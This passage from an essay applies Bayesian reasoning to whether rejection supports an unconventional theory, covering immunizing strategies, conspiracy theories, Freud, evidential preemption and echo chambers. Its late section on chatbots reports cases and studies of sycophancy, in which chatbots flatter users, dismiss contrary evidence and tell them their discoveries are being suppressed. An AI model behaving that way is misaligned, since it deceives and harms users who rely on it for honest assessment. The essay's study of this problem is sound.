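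More rejections raise the probability that the field has suppressed her theory, if it is true, and lower the probability that it is true. Suppose a field that suppresses a theory does so at every venue, and that venues otherwise decide independently at the rates given above. After ten rejections, the probability that the field has suppressed her theory, if it is true, is 98%, and the probability that it is true is about 1 in 1,760. She could then say with some justification, "If I'm right, they are suppressing me", but she would have much less reason than at the start to think she is right.

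A rejection would support her theory only if the field rejected a larger share of true theories than of false ones. With these figures, the field would have to suppress more than 98% of true theories for that to happen. So for a rejection to help her theory, she would have to be more than 98% sure, before sending it to anyone, that the field would suppress it if it were true.

She also can't justify 98% by counting the same letter more than once. Assuming the theory is true, her odds on suppression start at 1 to 19, and one rejection doubles them to 2 to 19. If she then counts the letter as further proof of what the field is like, when most of what she knows about the field comes from that letter, she doubles the odds again. Counting it five times raises them to 32 to 19, a probability of 63%. Someone who broods on a rejection for a week could easily do this by accident.

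A single explanation for all her rejections is also more probable than a new one for each. If one policy of refusing outsiders would account for three letters, and such a policy had a 1 in 20 chance of existing, her explanation has a 1 in 20 chance too. If she decides instead that one editor was jealous, another had a rival theory to protect and another was afraid of his board, and each of these independently had a 1 in 20 chance, the chance that all three are true is 1 in 8,000. Boudry makes a similar complaint about the argument that a designer made living things. He thinks its advocates may make assumptions about the designer's aims if a few assumptions account for many facts. But to explain the clumsier works of nature, they have to invent a separate intention for each one or say that nobody can know the designer's intentions, which he regards as a retreat.

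### Glorious and desperate rescues

The philosopher Michael Strevens worked out how blame should fall when a failed prediction counts against a theory and an auxiliary hypothesis jointly, and Poth and Dolega apply his analysis to conspiracy theories. Let h be the central belief, a the auxiliary hypothesis and e the awkward evidence. Strevens assumes that e affects h only by showing that h and a can't both be true, an assumption that other philosophers have disputed. With it, Bayes' rule gives:

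P(h | e) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] ÷ [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

The denominator is the probability of everything that e doesn't rule out, which is everything except h and a both being true. The numerator is the probability that h is true and a is false. The denominator can't be smaller than 1 − P(a | h), because P(h) is at most 1, so e never raises the probability of h. As Poth and Dolega put it, a central belief that someone has protected from refutation must still lose some credence at that moment.

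How much probability each belief loses depends on how probable both were at the start. Suppose that h and a are independent, and that h has a probability of 95%, like a theory with a long record of success, while a has a probability of 60%. After the evidence, h falls to 88% and a to 7%. Now suppose that h starts at 5% and a at 95%. Then h falls to 0.26%, and a only to about 94.8%. In both cases somebody can consistently keep h by giving up a, but in the second case they would be giving up the better-supported belief to save the worse-supported one.

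Strevens calls a rescue "glorious" when it correctly blames the auxiliary hypothesis, and "desperate" when people cling to the central belief and discard an auxiliary that was clearly better. His example of a glorious rescue is Neptune. Poth and Dolega add Watergate. People who suspected a conspiracy behind the 1972 break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters explained the Nixon administration's denials as a cover-up, and the Oval Office tapes later showed that they were right. Poth and Dolega's example of a desperate rescue involves the belief that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips in people through vaccines. A photograph shows Gates receiving a vaccine himself. A believer can reply that he bribed the nurse to inject salt water, but this means giving up trust in health workers, which has a far better track record than the conspiracy theory.

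The formula's obvious weakness is that it takes the starting probabilities as given. Someone who begins 95% sure that Gates planned the pandemic can apply it correctly, blame the nurse and remain nearly as sure as before. Poth and Dolega answer that people should set their starting probabilities by each belief's track record, and that enough contrary evidence will eventually overturn a badly supported belief. This seems right for someone who began with an honest mistake, but it helps less in judging a rescue when it is first proposed. Poth and Dolega concede that glorious and desperate rescues may differ only in degree, that many glorious ones may have looked desperate at the time, and that their analysis can't settle harder cases such as the CIA's alleged role in America's crack epidemic. Even in the Watergate case, they say that later evidence justified the suspicion "if only retrospectively".

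We can judge the researcher's equation without hindsight, however. The editor wrote, in two sentences, that it conflicts with a measurement. She can save the equation by blaming the measurement. But suppose the equation has a 1% chance of being right and the measurement has a 95% chance of being sound. If the two really do conflict, the equation's chance of being right drops to about 1 in 2,000. She may still be the exception. If she thinks so, she can do what Le Verrier and Adams did and predict what a better measurement would find.

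### Five ways to protect a belief

Someone who rescues a theory once accepts a drawback and carries on. In a chapter based on a paper with Johan Braeckman, Boudry examines how people defend a theory when they never want to accept any drawback. He distinguishes two kinds of protection. An *immunizing strategy* is an argument that a defender brings in from outside a belief system, making the system more or less invulnerable to evidence or criticism. An *epistemic defense mechanism* has the same effect but is part of the belief system's own structure.

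Astrologers, for instance, tend to make vague predictions. Astrology doesn't require this vagueness, so Boudry treats it as an immunizing strategy. Freud, by contrast, held that people repress painful truths and disguise their resistance as rational argument. If that is true, we should expect people to resist psychoanalysis and offer rational-sounding arguments against it. A psychoanalyst who explains criticism this way is applying the theory without needing to add anything to it.

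Boudry sorts the techniques into five types, which he finds in pseudoscience, religious cults, magic, alternative medicine and some academic philosophy.

Probably the most common way to protect a claim is to keep its meaning vague. A horoscope might come true in a dozen ways, and readers remember the way that it did. A defender can also change the meaning afterwards. Boudry describes how, when Christ did not visibly return in 1873–74 as predicted, Jehovah's Witnesses explained that he had returned as an invisible spirit. The researcher would be doing this if she presented her equation as a discovery about nature, then called it a new way of looking at things once somebody checked it against a measurement.

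*Postdiction* means inferring a hidden cause only after seeing the result. The magician James Randi once asked a water diviner why he left his failures out of his score. The diviner replied that his powers weren't working on those occasions, so he had only been guessing. Boudry finds the same reasoning in beliefs about ritual, where people conclude from a ritual's failure that someone must have performed it wrongly. A researcher can reason this way about reviewers too. If she decides whether a reviewer was competent only after reading the verdict, she will count only those who liked her paper as competent.

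Conspiracy thinking, Boudry's third type, turns missing or contrary evidence into a sign of concealment. The historian David Jacobs, who believes that aliens abduct people, explains his weak evidence by saying that the aliens cloud abductees' memories and alter what witnesses perceive. Some belief systems, such as Freud's, also explain in advance why outsiders will disbelieve them.

A defender may instead reject the standards others use to judge the theory. Many advocates of alternative medicine say that every patient is radically unique, which would make it pointless to compare a treated group with a control group. A rejected author might similarly claim that ordinary peer review can't assess a revolutionary theory. This claim has some merit, since reviewers do judge new work by existing standards. But an author who makes it can't consistently cite a favourable review as evidence for the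 theory.

People use what Boudry calls invisible escape clauses only when a claim is in trouble. Some believers in Bigfoot have suggested that nobody can catch the creature because it slips into another dimension. Some parapsychologists say that sceptical observers give off a negative psychic force that cancels the effect. If so, experiments with sceptics watching should turn out just as they would if nobody had psychic powers. An author can explain a rejection in the same way, by blaming an unconscious prejudice that no reviewer would admit to and no document would record.

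Boudry admits that the boundary between the two kinds of protection is often unclear. Parapsychologists may have first called psychic powers elusive to excuse failed experiments, but some now regard elusiveness as one of the field's main discoveries about them. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum insisted that critics should separate a theory from the tactics of its defenders. Boudry agrees where this is possible, but he asks who has the authority to say where the theory ends. He also argues that people need not plan these manoeuvres. They look cunning because of how the beliefs fit together, and someone can use them sincerely.

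The researcher's suppression story is clearly separate from her theory. Nothing in her equation implies that editors will refuse to print it, so the story is an immunizing strategy, and she could drop it without changing the theory. If her theory were instead about how professions bury inconvenient discoveries, she would find the story much harder to drop, because every rejection would look like an instance of what she was describing.

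### Whether it is always a fault

Philosophers disagree about whether resistance to contrary evidence is a fault, mainly in debates about conspiracy theories. These debates matter here because suppression that several people arrange in secret is a conspiracy.

Brian Keeley started the modern debate about conspiracy theories in 1999. He wrote that he knew of no other theories whose supporters treat evidence against them as evidence in favour, but he did not think that this condemned them. Conspirators, unlike the rocks a geologist studies, may try to mislead the person investigating them. If they exist, we should expect them to plant false evidence, so it isn't arbitrary to say that they have. Keeley noted that under a strict rule of falsifiability, people would have had to give up on Watergate too early. His own criterion for when to give up is less exact. As the investigation goes on, the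 believer has to distrust more and more people and institutions, and at some point the theory requires more scepticism than we can accept.

Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, thinks Keeley conceded too much. She proposes using "conspiracy theory" for a way of holding a belief in a conspiracy, in which the believer uses the conspiracy to dismiss any contrary evidence that could turn up in normal circumstances. Someone who thinks drug companies are hiding the power of acupuncture doesn't hold a conspiracy theory in this sense if she would start to doubt the conspiracy when acupuncture failed to cure her flu.

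Napolitano then argues that nobody can rationally hold a belief in this sealed way. By Bayes' rule, evidence leaves the probability of a belief unchanged only if the believer was already certain, or if the evidence is equally probable whether the belief is true or false. Nobody could rationally be certain of a secret plot. And all possible evidence can be equally probable either way only if the theory is extremely vague. Her example is the claim that some conspiracy lay behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and that the people responsible are hiding the truth. Any finding is compatible with that claim, but it predicts nothing and explains very little. A specific version, in which government officials demolished the Twin Towers with explosives planted in the steel beams, predicts, for instance, that investigators will find enough explosive residue. If they don't, the probability of the theory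 has to fall.

"The establishment is against me" fits any letter a researcher could receive, so no letter supports it. "This editor refuses all work by people without a university post" is a much better hypothesis, because it would count heavily against it if the editor had published even one paper by such a person.

Napolitano also finds it hard to see how contrary evidence could support a conspiracy theory, since at best it could be neutral. Keeley had said that believers think it does. The table of a million theories suggests why they might think so. A rejection lowered the probability that the theory was true, but slightly raised the probability that it was both true and suppressed. Believers who don't separate the two claims can honestly say that the rejection fitted their view.

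In *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (2022), Boudry defends a moderate but general suspicion of conspiracy theories. He accepts that history is full of real conspiracies, including the murder of Julius Caesar and al-Qaeda's plot behind the 2001 attacks. But he cites the philosopher David Lewis's observation that a single event usually leaves many separate traces. A burglar who wipes away one footprint still has to remove the next one, the fingerprints and the signs of disturbed dust. A plot among several people over several months leaves far more to clean up. Someone who defends a theory by repeatedly explaining away missing traces therefore ends up positing conspirators with almost supernatural intelligence and power, and Boudry thinks nearly all popular conspiracy theories have this defect. He concedes that we can't easily estimate how many conspiracies stay hidden, because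 we hear only about the exposed ones.

His opponents, known as *particularists*, want to judge each theory on its own evidence. They can reply that many unofficial suspicions turned out to be correct without the plotters needing extraordinary abilities, such as the suspicion that the FBI was running a covert campaign against domestic political groups. Many people can also help keep something quiet without being in on a plot, because they are following instructions or because their interests happen to coincide. In academic fields, reviewers who have all built their careers on one approach can likewise be unwelcoming to another without coordinating.

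A particularist can also object that critics use "self-sealing" in three senses without distinguishing them. It may mean that believers resist contrary evidence to some degree, which everyone does and which is often sensible. It may mean that they could in principle explain away any evidence, as defenders of any theory could, which Duhem and Quine showed. Or it may mean that they actually do explain away everything, however implausible the explanations become. Only this last behavior is irrational, and critics have mostly offered anecdotes to show that conspiracy theorists do this. People who argue with a stubborn person often feel that no evidence would move him, but he may well feel the same about them.

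The philosopher Steve Clarke concludes that the fault lies with people. He argues that any theory can be self-sealing or not, depending on how its supporters behave, and that the fault arises when some of them keep adding more and more desperate auxiliary hypotheses. Charles Sturt University's *When conspiracy theorists win; study examines conspiracy theories* describes his further argument that some respectable theories involving conspiracies, such as the accepted account of Watergate, were at first dismissed as "just conspiracy theories". This is a good reason not to treat the label as a refutation. But it concerns dismissed theories that were later accepted, and it doesn't show how many theories were dismissed for each one accepted.

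Clarke's and Napolitano's views are more similar than they seem. Both locate the fault in how someone holds a belief, and particularists don't deny that total immunity to evidence would be irrational. Much of the remaining disagreement is factual and concerns how many people are immune to evidence.

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that short conversations with an AI model, which gave people evidence about the conspiracy theory they believed, reduced their belief by about 20%. The reduction lasted, and it also occurred in people whose belief was deeply entrenched. This suggests that believers in general can respond to evidence, though an overall drop of 20% could include some people whose belief didn't change at all. Most of the belief also remained. And the participants believed theories about public events, whereas the researcher has spent three years on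 her own theory and may find it much harder to give up.

Costello and his colleagues suspected that earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had failed because the evidence wasn't compelling enough or didn't address what each person believed. If so, an author who dismisses form letters hasn't shown that she is immune to evidence, since a form letter contains no argument. The two-sentence reply about her main equation addresses her own theory and points to a measurement she can look up, so how she responds to it is a much better indication of whether she has protected her theory from evidence.

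## Predicting rejection in advance

So far the researcher has explained each rejection after it arrived, but she could also predict one. Before sending her paper to a twelfth venue, she writes to a friend that the editor will reject it because people in the field have built careers on the old equation and can't risk looking at hers. Three weeks later a form rejection arrives, and she forwards it to her friend, saying her prediction was correct.

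Predicting rejection in advance seems better than explaining it afterward. An author who has already seen a result can fit an explanation to it, so scientists rightly give more credit for predicting a result. Nobody can accuse an author who predicted rejection of inventing her explanation after reading the rejection letter.

### What the prediction is worth

How much a successful prediction supports a theory depends on how likely the same result would have been if the theory were false. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated. The planets keep to a narrow band that runs the full 360 degrees around the sky. If his calculation had been worthless and Neptune had been equally likely to be anywhere in that band, it would have been within a degree of his position, on either side, about once in 180 times. His success could therefore multiply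 the odds that his calculation was right by as much as 180.

If the researcher correctly predicts rejection, the odds that her theory is right rise by a factor of about 1.01 at most, because in the earlier example her field rejects 99% of false theories. A form letter is almost as likely if the theory is wrong as if it is right and the field can't face it. Predicting the letter in advance stops her from fitting her story to the result, but it doesn't turn a nearly certain result into strong evidence. Similarly, a man who predicts that his lottery ticket will lose because the organisers dislike him will nearly always see it lose, but the loss is not good evidence that they dislike him.

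She could make a riskier prediction, for instance that editors who have published work on the old equation will refuse her paper and all the others will accept it. If her theory is wrong, most of the others will refuse it too, so the predicted split would be real evidence for the theory. But nearly all of that evidence would come from the acceptances, so she would no longer be arguing from rejection.

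### Freud and his critics

Sigmund Freud's prediction of rejection was harder to dismiss than hers because it followed from his theory that people resist painful truths. He thought he could observe this resistance in treatment. *Resistance in analysis*, an entry in the online psychoanalysis encyclopedia No Subject, describes how a resisting patient's associations stop short or wander from the theme, and how the patient may feel pain on approaching it.

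Freud then applied the idea to his readers. In *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis* (1920), first published in German in 1917, he wrote that the difficulty was emotional, not intellectual. He said the theory estranged people's feelings, which made them less inclined to accept it. He added that this amounted to the theory being hard to understand, since people struggle to understand a subject they approach without sympathy. He also described psychoanalysis as a third blow to human self-love, after the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin.

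In *The Resistances to Psycho-Analysis*, Freud (1925) acknowledged some ordinary causes of hostility to psychoanalysis. Doctors looked for physical explanations, philosophers took "mental" to mean "conscious", and he cautiously raised the question of whether antisemitism had played a part. But he thought that the strongest resistance was emotional, and that people in general were behaving towards psychoanalysis just as individual patients did under treatment. He found this alarming, because it made the whole human race his patient, but also consoling, because everything was happening as his theory implied it would.

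The consolation is a mistake for the same reason as the researcher's forwarded letter. Suppose that psychoanalysis is false and that small boys don't unconsciously desire their mothers. A theory claiming that they do would still have offended people in Freud's Vienna, and antisemites would have disliked a false theory by a Jewish author as much as a true one. Some critics would also have rejected the theory because they had found its errors. Hostility was therefore at least as likely if Freud was wrong as if he was right. To count as evidence for his theory, a reaction would have to be one that a true theory provokes and an equally offensive false theory doesn't.

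Freud answered a similar complaint about his work with patients in *Konstruktionen in der Analyse* (1937), published in English as "Constructions in Analysis" in the International Journal of Psycho-Analysis (1938). According to this complaint, analysts play "heads I win, tails you lose" with their constructions, which are guesses about forgotten parts of a patient's early life. The analyst takes the patient's agreement as a sign that the guess is right, but treats disagreement as resistance, which also counts in the guess's favor.

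He replied that analysts don't take either answer at face value. A patient may say yes to be polite or to avoid going deeper. A no may come from resistance, but it may also mean that the construction is incomplete. *Excerpts from Must Read Books & Articles on Mental Health Topics* reproduces a much earlier passage in which he wrote that a patient's initial trust or distrust hardly matters. He treated a construction as only a conjecture until he found indirect confirmation, such as new memories that extended it, a revealing slip of the tongue, or in some patients a sudden worsening of symptoms. He thought a wrong construction would leave the patient unaffected.

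This is a good reply to the complaint as stated. If new memories follow right guesses more often than wrong ones, their appearance is evidence for a guess and their absence is evidence against it, so the patient's yes or no hardly matters.

Freud's test is less convincing in practice, because a patient who has just heard the analyst's guess may produce memories to match, even if the guess is wrong. Freud said that people had greatly exaggerated the danger of suggestion, but he had no comparison that would show this. Grünbaum later made this problem central to his criticism of psychoanalysis. Freud also gave no fixed rule for deciding which associations confirm a construction, so the analyst who had proposed it was usually the one who judged them.

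Even if we accept the reply for patients, it can't justify what Freud said about his critics. He could follow a patient's associations for months, but all he had from a professor who wrote a hostile review was the review itself. By his own standard of 1937, an analyst can learn very little from a bare no, and it is hard to see how he could draw consolation from many of them. If the professor gave reasons, they might be sound even if wounded feelings had led him to look for them, and Freud could find out only by examining them.

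### A warning from someone the listener trusts

Unlike the researcher, her friend can't judge the equation himself, and he has to decide what to make of the editor's refusal after she has warned him about it.

In *Evidential Preemption* (2021), the philosopher Endre Begby describes a speaker who makes a claim and warns listeners that they will later meet evidence against it, implying that this evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already taken it into account. Begby argues that such a warning can change what it is rational for listeners to believe later. One of his examples is the television commentator Bill O'Reilly, who told viewers in 2015 that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were technology and the cost of doing business.

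Begby's main argument is that if the friend is justified in believing the researcher about her theory, he must also be justified in thinking that she has weighed the evidence properly. Her warning is part of her assessment of that evidence, so he can't reasonably accept the theory on her word but not the warning. The editor's refusal therefore adds nothing that he hadn't already allowed for. Begby also gives a probabilistic version of the argument, in which expected evidence changes belief less than surprising evidence does.

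The conclusion is uncomfortable because the friend has made no obvious mistake. Begby thinks manipulators exploit this, a practice he calls "epistemic grooming". He also thinks warnings have honest uses. For example, a doctor might tell new parents that they will read frightening stories about a vaccine, and explain what is wrong with the stories. This helps the parents with evidence they would find hard to judge alone.

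Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning itself gives a listener almost no reason to dismiss the people it warns about. He imagines asking a stranger for the time and hearing that it is 2 PM, although other people may say that it is 4 PM. The warning should make him less confident that it is 2 PM, because he has just learned that people disagree. Begby can answer that disagreement about the time is odd, and that warnings work where people have known reasons to mislead one another. So Butzer gives a second example, the American Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. If a random passer-by says that the decision was wrong and that others will defend it, the warning gives him no reason to ignore the next passer-by who defends it. A professor of constitutional law who says the same thing can give him a reason to discount what he hears in a bar.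 But he would have discounted it even without her warning, because she knows more about the subject, and the warning gives him no reason to discount an equally expert colleague who disagrees with her.

Some invented numbers show where the two philosophers disagree. Suppose the friend is 80% sure of the theory on the researcher's word alone, and editors reject 20% of true theories like hers and 95% of false ones. If a rejection then surprises him, his odds fall from 4:1 to about 0.84:1, leaving him 46% sure. Suppose instead that she warns him, and he is certain that her prediction about the editor is correct. He should drop to 46% as soon as he hears the warning, and he stays there when the letter comes. As Butzer says, the warning has only changed when he takes the rejection into account, although it may look as though it has protected the theory.

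The friend could reasonably stay at 80% if he knew, when he chose that figure, that she had already considered the editors' objections, and if he had reason to think she judges those objections better than the editors do. Begby's argument is strongest in this case. But someone who knows her mainly as a friend may have no such reason.

The order in which people hear things causes another problem for Begby. The philosopher Thomas Kelly imagines two experts, Smith and Jones, each ready to warn a listener against the other, with a coin toss deciding whom the listener meets first. It would be absurd for the coin toss to determine what the listener ends up believing. Begby accepts this, but he says that a warning can still work when the listener has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones. Butzer answers that even then, Smith has revealed that an apparently credible person disagrees,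 and the listener should take that into account at once. He also tells readers at the end of his paper that any defence Begby mounts will fail. Butzer's argument seems stronger, although Smith's disclosure may have only a small effect if Smith is a known expert.

### Echo chambers

A warning is harder to resist when everyone the listener trusts repeats it. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of closed community that people often confuse. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear outside voices, perhaps only because they get their news from like-minded friends. Members of an echo chamber may hear outsiders all the time but have learned to distrust them. Telling people what they have missed can burst a bubble, but it may do nothing in an echo chamber, or even make matters worse.

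A community may have what Nguyen calls a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism, a set of beliefs that turns outside disagreement into support. He imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of everyone outside the group, and that outsiders will call the group a cult. Following Begby, Nguyen says that when outsiders do call it a cult, the followers have some reason to trust their leader more, because his prediction came true.

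The leader's correct prediction that outsiders would reject the group gives his followers less reason to trust him than he suggests. It shows that he knows what outsiders say about groups like his, but a leader who had invented the ghosts would know that too. If honest and dishonest leaders would make the same prediction with the same success, that success shouldn't change how much the followers trust either of them.

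Nguyen's real-world example is Pizzagate, the theory that prominent Democrats ran a child sex-trafficking ring from a pizza restaurant. Edgar Welch, a member of an online Pizzagate forum, forced his way into the restaurant with an assault rifle, found no captive children, and surrendered to the police. Other members decided that he was a paid actor and that his report confirmed the conspiracy. Presumably they would also have taken a report of captive children as confirmation.

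Besides counting copied judgements as independent, people can make the opposite mistake of treating independent judgements as copied. Nguyen points out that members of echo chambers do this to outsiders who reached a conclusion separately, treating them as mouthpieces for a single source. The researcher would do the same if she decided, without evidence, that one clique controlled all her editors.

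Distrust of outsiders isn't always a fault. Nguyen says that an opponent of the Nazis during their rise in Germany would have done well to believe that most people around him were corrupt and out to undermine his true beliefs. A teenager raised in an echo chamber might hold similar beliefs about the outside world. She might actively look for new sources and check each one against what she knows, but become more mistaken with every check. Nguyen thinks that much of the fault then lies with the community rather than with her.

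Nguyen proposes that someone in her position would have to suspend all her beliefs about whom to trust, and everything she had learned from the people she trusted, then start again by giving every source the same provisional trust. He calls this a "social epistemic reboot". The reasoning resembles Kelly's coin toss. If meeting the outside world first would have led her to reject the community's view, then her belief depends on the order of her education when it should depend on the evidence. Nguyen admits that a reboot may be more than we can expect of anyone, and that people who have an explanation for everything see no need for one.

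Some people do leave such communities. Derek Black grew up as the son of a neo-Nazi and became a teenage star of white nationalist radio. At college most students shunned him, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, began inviting him to Shabbat dinners and gradually won his trust. Black spent years rebuilding his worldview and later spoke out against the movement. Nguyen concludes that repairing trust matters more than supplying facts. One case can't show how often this works, and the experiment by Costello and his colleagues suggests that facts can help more than he allows.

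Welch's case suggests another way out, though his method was criminal and dangerous. He stopped believing the forum's claim about the restaurant when he saw the place for himself. The forum members who rejected his report had only his word. As Nguyen stresses, most scientific evidence reaches us through other people, so we can't always check in person. But the researcher's main equation gives a number, and if she can measure it herself or watch someone else do it, her opinion of the editors needn't affect what she sees.

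### Chatbots and imagined discoveries

The AI model in Costello's experiment argued against what people believed, but many chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. This happens partly because companies train models on users' ratings, and users often give high ratings to answers that agree with them. An author with a rejected theory can now get from a chatbot a warning about the experts and an explanation of their silence, without belonging to any community.

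eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, wrote for people who believe that they have made a major discovery with the help of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The post lists signs that such a person may be mistaken. The model has confirmed the breakthrough, either in a long conversation or with its memory of earlier ones switched on. The user hasn't published peer-reviewed work in the area. The theory combines several fields and contains words such as "recursive", "quantum" or "emergent". The model may have praised the user's brilliance, or given an assurance that the user isn't crazy. It may also have told the user that having doubts shows that the breakthrough is valid.

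Treating an author's doubt about their own theory as a sign that it is right repeats the mistake of treating rejection by others as confirmation. A person may doubt a real discovery, but they may also doubt an imagined one, and they have better reason to doubt the imagined one. If doubt supported the theory, confidence would have to count against it, and a chatbot's praise for doubt is unlikely to include this point.

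In the post, eggsyntax also mentions that these users are often puzzled or frustrated when the people they contact don't reply, and warns that a user who receives a critical assessment will be tempted to show it to the original chatbot, which will probably explain why the criticism is wrong. None of the signs proves a theory false. Plenty of people with sound ideas haven't published before, and eggsyntax says that an LLM's involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea. The list is based on experience of such cases, not on a count of how often each sign accompanies a real discovery.

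The best-known case is Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto, whose story Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the *New York Times* in August 2025. Over three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, Brooks came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He wrote to experts and government agencies, and hardly anyone answered. He asked the chatbot dozens of times whether the idea was real, and it kept reassuring him. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) notes that he eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy and still went on. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real.

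Brooks was right to ask for a check, but he kept asking a source that would have reassured him whether or not the theory was sound. The likelihood ratio for praise from such a source is close to 1, as it is for a form letter from a journal that rejects nearly everything. The second chatbot hadn't spent weeks helping him build the theory, so its answer could depend more on whether the theory was any good.

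In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had caused psychological harm, according to the users themselves or their families. Nine of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from personal contacts that contradicted what they had been discussing. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that discovering "something they have worked very hard to suppress" had put the user in danger. In another conversation, a chatbot predicted that the user would face interviews and some monitoring, and then win validation and trust. Someone who believes that prediction can take an official's silence as a sign of monitoring and keep waiting for validation.

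In the study, a model labelled 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as attributing grand significance to users or their ideas. But when people checked a sample of 20 messages, most of them agreed with only 4 of the 13 that the model had marked, so the true share may be much lower. The label for explaining away contrary evidence was even less reliable, since the people checking it didn't agree on a single example. The logs therefore show that chatbots have told users that others are suppressing their discoveries, but not how often. The study's 19 participants had also come forward because something had gone badly wrong, so the study can't show how common such conversations are among ordinary users.

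Most of these conversations were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how other models would respond. It took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the users and had each model write the chatbot's next reply at every point. Another model then judged the replies. It flagged 50.3% of GPT-4o's new replies for delusional content, a category that includes claims to be conscious as well as endorsements of impossible theories, compared with 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. The rate of sycophancy was 35.5% for GPT-4o and about 21% for GPT-5.4. Newer models weren't always better, since one version of xAI's Grok 4.20 produced delusional content in about 70% of its replies.

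Longer conversations led to more delusional content. In GPT-5.4, 100 more earlier messages raised the rate by about 4 percentage points, even after allowing for how much delusional content the original chatbot had already produced. The test measures whether a model will join in a delusion that another chatbot has helped to develop. It doesn't show whether the same model would have let the delusion develop that far, because its own replies never became part of the conversation.

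Neither study can establish that sycophancy causes people to believe false things, since people who already held strange beliefs may have had longer conversations. Chandra and colleagues tried to isolate the cause with a mathematical model. A simulated user starts out undecided between two answers, one of them true. In each round she states one of the answers as her opinion, with a probability proportional to how strongly she believes it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most increase her belief in the opinion she just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

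Each report multiplies the odds on the answer it supports by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure once one side has twelve more reports than the other. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often she became 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened significantly more often when only 10% of the replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, did less harm.

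Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When the chatbot has two pieces of evidence to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one points to the false answer. So a truthful chatbot can still support the user in 64% of the rounds in which she states the false opinion, whereas an impartial one would do so in 40%. She takes each report as a fair sample, so she becomes more confident in the false opinion and states it more often.

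The researchers also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how much. She went wrong far less often, but when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, she still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that level, she noticed the sycophancy more easily and stopped relying on the replies. She found it harder to detect sycophancy in a chatbot that stuck to true facts than in one that made things up.

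Bayes' rule limits how often this informed user can go wrong. Imagine 198 such users, 99 for whom the true answer is "yes" and 99 for whom it is "no". If their beliefs about how chatbots behave are accurate, at least 99 in 100 of those who become 99% sure of "no" will be right. Only 99 users can be right about "no", so at most one can be wrong. The informed user's chance of becoming 99% sure of the false answer, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, is therefore at most about 1 in 99. The much higher rates, of up to a half, came from users who reasoned flawlessly but wrongly assumed that the chatbot was impartial.

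The simulated user also has nobody else to ask. Brooks got a second opinion, and it ended his belief. But the user who brought articles and personal contacts' accounts to the chatbot also had outside evidence, and let the chatbot decide how much it mattered.

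## How often unconventional proposals succeed

The researcher's result depends on the probability she started with, however she weighs her ten rejections. Instead of guessing that probability, she could estimate it from a base rate, which is how often proposals like hers have succeeded.

To estimate how often unconventional proposals succeed, someone has to count all of them, including the forgotten ones, set a standard of success before looking at the results, and wait long enough for evidence to support the good ones. People who argue from rejection usually offer a few remembered names instead. A common example is Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that continents drift, decades before most geologists agreed. Suppose someone could list fifty such cases. If communities had rejected 100 theories in all, half of them were right, and if they had rejected five million, 1 in 100,000 was. The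 list would look the same in both cases, because hardly anyone writes about people who were rejected and wrong. The list also has no fixed standard of success. Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about the forces that move them, and an admirer can count him as a success without mentioning his error.

### The wartime invention boards

One of the few large counts of such proposals comes from the First World War. In July 1915, the US Navy Secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Thomas Edison to head what became the Naval Consulting Board, a group of inventors and engineers who would look for neglected ideas. Daniels worried that the Navy's bureaus were too busy to give crude but promising suggestions the attention they deserved.

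According to Scott's official history, *Naval Consulting Board of the United States* (1920), the board and the Navy Department received about 110,000 ideas from the public. Examiners sent about 110 of them to the board's expert committees, and one went into production. Several others reached development and might have come into use later.

The National Park Service's *Thomas Edison and Military Preparedness* (2018) identifies the one success as the Ruggles orientator, a pivoting seat that simulated the motion of an aircraft. Its inventor, W. G. Ruggles, had noticed as a child that he couldn't direct his muscles in the usual way when upside down. When he took up aviation, he wanted to know whether he was fit to fly. He had lived with surgeons, spent a lot of time in gymnasiums and was mechanically inclined, so he knew something about every part of the problem.

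The same Park Service page gives the same figures of 110 and one, but puts the number of suggestions the board received at only about 11,000. The official history's larger figure is more believable, because Scott gives it repeatedly and mentions that about 30,000 of the ideas had been cross-indexed by subject.

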